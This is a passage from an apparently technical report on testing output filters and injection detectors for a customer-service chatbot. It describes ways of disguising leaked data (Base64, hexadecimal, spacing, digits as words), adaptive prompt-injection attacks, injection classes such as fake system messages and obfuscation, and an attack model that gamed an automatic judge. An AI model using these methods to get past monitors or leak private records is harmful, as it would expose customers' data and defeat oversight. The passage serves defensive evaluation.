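Labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in CoSnitch the attacker's text arrived as if the user had typed it. A system that labelled this text as Tomas's own would carry out the attacker's plan, as far as its other rules allowed. The application has to treat text from a link as untrusted until Tomas has read it and chosen to submit it. Instructions saved in an assistant's memory need labels that last as long as the memory does. Otherwise, the assistant could treat text from a hostile web page as a trusted preference weeks later.

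The simpler controls do not help when the user is the attacker, because a visitor who persuades Norvane's bot to disclose Ilse's number receives it in the reply window, which is a permitted destination. Labels can cover this case if the software treats the reply as a message to that visitor. Ilse's record would be labelled as readable only by Ilse and Norvane's staff, and the software would block any reply based on it to a visitor who had not logged in as Ilse. The block would apply whether the number appeared in digits, words or hexadecimal. It would also stop a harmless answer about a power cut in Quay Lane if the model had read Ilse's record before writing the answer.

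## How detector coverage is tested, and what the tests leave out

Norvane will probably make some mistakes with its labels and permitted destinations, so it still wants a good filter on its replies. Suppose a supplier advertises one with 95 percent recall. That figure depends on which replies the supplier tested, how hard anyone tried to get past the filter, how many harmless replies it blocked, and what the supplier counted as a disclosure.

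### What goes into a coverage figure

In the earlier example, changing only the mix of test replies raised the recall of Norvane's own filter from 75 to 95 percent. A supplier that tests only plain English replies has not measured recall on replies in Base64 or Finnish.

The calculation behind a recall figure also needs checking. *PRISM* reports a recall of only 0.712 for its monitor, even though the monitor let no secret through. Without any defence, 71.2 percent of the 2,000 tasks leaked a secret, so the monitor prevented a leak in 71.2 percent of all tasks. For seven of the eight other defences compared, the reported recall also equals the drop in the leak rate. The researchers seem to have divided the number of prevented leaks by all the tasks instead of only those that leaked without a defence. They explain the figure differently, as recall before a final check, but they also report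 that this check caught nothing extra. By the usual definition, the monitor's recall would be 100 percent and the next best defence's would be 79 percent instead of 56.

Recall per attempt also understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. If a filter misses a share m of disclosures at random, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

A detector with 95 percent recall has a miss rate, m, of 0.05. If its misses were random, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past it. In practice, misses are rarely random. A pattern filter that misses digits written as words will miss them every time, so an attacker who discovers this needs only one more attempt.

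Norvane should also ask for the false-alarm rate at the same setting. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low rate. Even if the filter flags none of 300 harmless replies, its true false-alarm rate could be about 1 percent, or 10,000 of Norvane's million replies.

### Ten replies scored three ways

Suppose Norvane wants to protect two facts, Ilse's account number and her overdue bill. It tests ten replies to a stranger and scores them in three ways. The first method searches for an exact copy of the account number. The second decodes Base64 and hexadecimal and removes added spaces before running the same search. The third asks a language model that has not seen Ilse's record whether the reply discloses private information. The model's verdicts in this example are invented.

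| Reply | Exact copy | After decoding | Judge of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The account number in its usual form | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| 2. The same number in a Finnish sentence | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| 3. The number in Base64 | Safe | Leak | Leak |
| 4. The number in hexadecimal | Safe | Leak | Safe |
| 5. The number with a space after every character | Safe | Leak | Leak |
| 6. The number with its digits as words | Safe | Safe | Leak |
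| 7. A Finnish sentence about Ilse's overdue bill | Safe | Safe | Leak |
| 8. A letter offering Ilse a payment plan | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 9. A made-up account number that nobody holds | Safe | Safe | Leak |
| 10. A polite refusal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Leaks counted** | **2** | **5** | **7** |

The first eight replies all disclose something. The judge's total comes closest to eight, but this is partly luck, because its false alarm on the made-up number cancels out one of its two misses.

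The scoring method affects the filter's result even more. Suppose Norvane's filter blocks only exact copies of account numbers that Norvane has issued, so it stops replies 1 and 2. If the test also counts only exact copies as leaks, the filter caught both and has a recall of 100 percent. A filter will always get a perfect score from a test that detects leaks the same way it does. If the test decodes the replies first, the filter caught two of five leaks, or 40 percent. By the judge's count it caught two of seven, or 29 percent, and its true recall is 25 percent.

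The main benchmark in *PRISM* counts only plain copies of a secret as leaks, although it includes 151 tasks of a kind called "encoded leak". The monitor's leak rate on those tasks is zero, but an encoded secret would have counted as safe. *MAGPIE* and the study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also look for exact values. Exact matching is reasonable for measuring refusal, since an exact copy is easy to find and hard to dispute, but it can't show whether a filter handles encodings.

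Other researchers decode the output before checking it. Zhang and colleagues translated extracted system prompts back into English before comparing them, and Fairoze and colleagues read a social security number from text features they had chosen in advance. Decoding works well when the tester knows how the data will be disguised.

Sahu and colleagues used a judge that counted anything that could help someone reconstruct the system prompt as a leak, including encoded copies, fragments and paraphrases. They also gave the judge the original prompt, so it could have recognised that a number like the one in reply 9 was made up.

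The SaTML competition avoided the problem by making attackers submit the secret they had found. This counts a leaked secret in any disguise the attacker can undo, though it also counts lucky guesses if the secret is short. Norvane could do something similar by giving the replies to someone who has not seen Ilse's record and asking them to work out her account number.

### Errors by automatic judges

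A judge can make the same mistakes when scoring a test as when serving as a detector. If it misses secrets with dots between the characters, as the judge in *PRISM* nearly always did, the test will show almost no leaks of that kind, however many there were.

Sahu and colleagues checked a random sample of their judge model's verdicts against human labels. But the same model also wrote the stricter system prompts in their second experiment. If it tends to miss certain leaks, those prompts could look safer than they are.

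Attackers can also exploit an automatic score. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attack a defence and found that the model could raise its score by repeating a string many times, although the higher score was no evidence that the defence had failed. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

When a model labels test data, high overall agreement with human reviewers can hide errors on rare cases. In *LLMail-Inject*, by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), a model labelled which emails in a large collection were real attack attempts. The researchers reviewed 200 of its labels and agreed with 198. Both errors involved very indirect attempts, which suggests the model would do worse on a collection made up mostly of these.

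### Attackers who adapt

Many tests replay a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks with attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks came from software that proposed a text, checked the result and tried again. Others came from a public competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

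Four of the 12 defences were injection detectors. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth. On a subset of the tests, the automated attacks broke 69 percent of the scenarios, while the human participants together broke all of them. This comparison favours the humans, since only one of several hundred people had to break each scenario, but it is still a good reason to include people in a test.

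Nasr and colleagues gave the attack software each injection detector's confidence score, which an operator would normally hide. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not what resources an attack would need. Their attack success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an ordinary visitor would succeed.

LLMail-Inject gives a better idea of the effort involved. It was a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Contestants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps of each attempt had worked, but could not see the assistant's replies. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant sent the right content to the right address. In one level of the contest, that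 content was a profit forecast from another email.

In the first phase, fewer than 1 percent of about 371,000 attempts succeeded, but many teams eventually got through. On the profit-forecast level with the stronger of two assistants, 60 percent of teams beat a text classifier, 32 percent beat a language model acting as judge, and 17 percent beat all the defences combined. Across all levels, teams that succeeded had made an average of 89 earlier attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge.

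Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the defences on 25,323 attack emails that had made an assistant use its email tool. The judge caught 99.4 percent, but even with recall that high, a third of teams could get through because they could keep trying. Two versions of the text classifier caught 60 and 68 percent of these emails, but only 43 and 49 percent of those from a second phase with stronger defences. The classifiers were the same for both sets, so the attacks had probably become harder to detect.

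In that second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on the stronger assistant. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, report that combining injection detectors did not stop their attacks, though their access to confidence scores may partly explain the difference. The LLMail-Inject organisers had changed several defences at once, so their result doesn't show which change helped.

### What public attack collections contain

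Testers who replay old attacks also need to know how many of them are duplicates. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Duplicates can badly distort a test, because a detector that recognises one popular attack gets credit for every copy.

Damianakis and Psounis then built PIAtlas, which classifies attacks by how the text gets a model to comply. Each of its six classes describes something the attacker can change while asking for the same thing, and an attack can belong to several classes. The researchers used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject.

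| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction, for instance by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for instance with a fake system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as urgency or authority | 29% | 67% |
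| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a game or a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, for instance by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

Common benchmarks for AI agents cover only two to four of the six attack classes, and none includes scenario framing. A defence can therefore score well on a benchmark that leaves out several kinds of attack. The contest's attackers, who faced working defences, used fake sources, obfuscation and social pressure much more than the benchmarks do.

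The gap between the benchmarks and the contest is largest for obfuscation. One of the researchers checked the model's labels by labelling 300 templates without seeing its answers. The model had applied the obfuscation label slightly too often, and correcting for this lowered obfuscation's share to 4.6 percent in the benchmarks and 63 percent in the contest. The margins of error are far from overlapping, so labelling mistakes do not explain the difference.

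The two-thirds figure may still be specific to this contest. The sample over-represents emails that triggered the assistant's email tool, and the organisers' defences may have rewarded obfuscation more than other defences would. Obfuscation here includes rewording, padding and instructions written as code, as well as encodings and other languages, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the attackers used something like Base64. Of 13 public incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only one used obfuscation, or two counting a documented variant. Real attackers may have little need for obfuscation when a plain instruction works.

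### From injection detectors to data detectors

These results concern text entering a model. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal, so it does not record whether an attacker asked for the stolen data in Base64 or Finnish. None of the defences in LLMail-Inject searched the outgoing email for sensitive data, so participants had no reason to disguise the profit forecast. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, none of which was a sensitive-data detector.

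An output filter has some advantages over an injection detector. It can hold a copy of Ilse's account number, while nobody can list every hostile instruction for an injection detector. The attacker also has less control over the text that the filter inspects. The attacker chooses every word of an injected email but has to get the model to write the disguised reply, and the model may refuse or make mistakes.

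A visitor to Norvane's website can see whether a reply arrived and, if it did not, try another form of the request. Adaptive attacks need this kind of feedback. It therefore seems safe to assume that fixed tests overstate the coverage of data detectors too, though by how much is unknown. Norvane cannot use the 90 percent attack success rate or the 99.4 percent recall as an estimate for its own filter.

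### A test for an output filter

Norvane can begin with 300 invented customer records, so that no real data is at risk. For each record, it writes the account number in every form it can think of, including plain text, several encodings, look-alike characters, separators, digits as words and configuration files. It also writes private facts in prose, then puts all of this into replies in each language its customers use. It should report recall separately for every form and language. The number of records also matters, because a filter that catches all of 30 examples of one form could still miss nearly 10 percent of replies containing it. Catching 300 out of 300 lowers that limit to about 1 percent.

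Each disclosure in the test needs to be paired with a harmless message in the same form. For example, an account number in Base64 could be paired with a boiler part code in Base64. If the filter blocks both, it is detecting Base64 rather than the account number. To measure the false-alarm rate, Norvane also needs a large sample of ordinary replies, including many with payment links, meter readings or Finnish text, and replies to customers asking about their own accounts.

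Norvane should first send the prepared replies straight to the filter. If it tests only through the chatbot, a refusal leaves the filter with nothing to catch, and the filter looks better than it is. Norvane should then test the whole system, because it can't work out the overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of the separate controls. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the defences missed about half of the retrieved emails, and about 11 percent of all retrieved emails made the assistant use its email tool. Multiplying these rates gives about 6 percent, but only 2 percent of the emails did both, because those that avoided detection were much less likely to make the assistant use the tool.

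The full test should include attempts spread over several sessions and whole conversations, such as one in which a visitor asks for one digit at a time. Someone who sees only the replies can then try to reconstruct the secret. Norvane also has to watch every outgoing channel, because a tester who read only the chat window would have missed all three ReLeak attacks. It can set up its own server in place of the attacker's and check what arrives there through images, links, tool calls and code.

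If a judge scores the replies, people should check a random sample that includes replies the judge marked safe. Suppose the judge flags leaks in 7 percent of replies, and people who check 200 of them find six missed leaks and two false alarms. The corrected rate is 7 percent plus (6 − 2)/200, or 9 percent. Damianakis and Psounis corrected their class shares similarly.

After the prepared tests, Norvane should give a few skilled people a description of the filter and several days to beat it. It should report how many succeeded, how many attempts they needed, and what share of attempts worked. Nasr and colleagues point out that such a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Still, it is much better evidence for the filter if people who knew the design and had plenty of time failed to beat it than if attacks from an old list failed.

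Norvane has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, even if the filter stays the same, because a new model may refuse different requests or encode text more accurately. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contest's attacks on other models, the success rate ranged from 23 to 58 percent. Norvane also has to retest when it adds a tool, changes the system prompt or updates the filter. It should keep one set of replies unchanged so that it can compare results over time. For each round, it should also write a new set that the filter's developers have never seen, because otherwise they may gradually tune the filter to the test.
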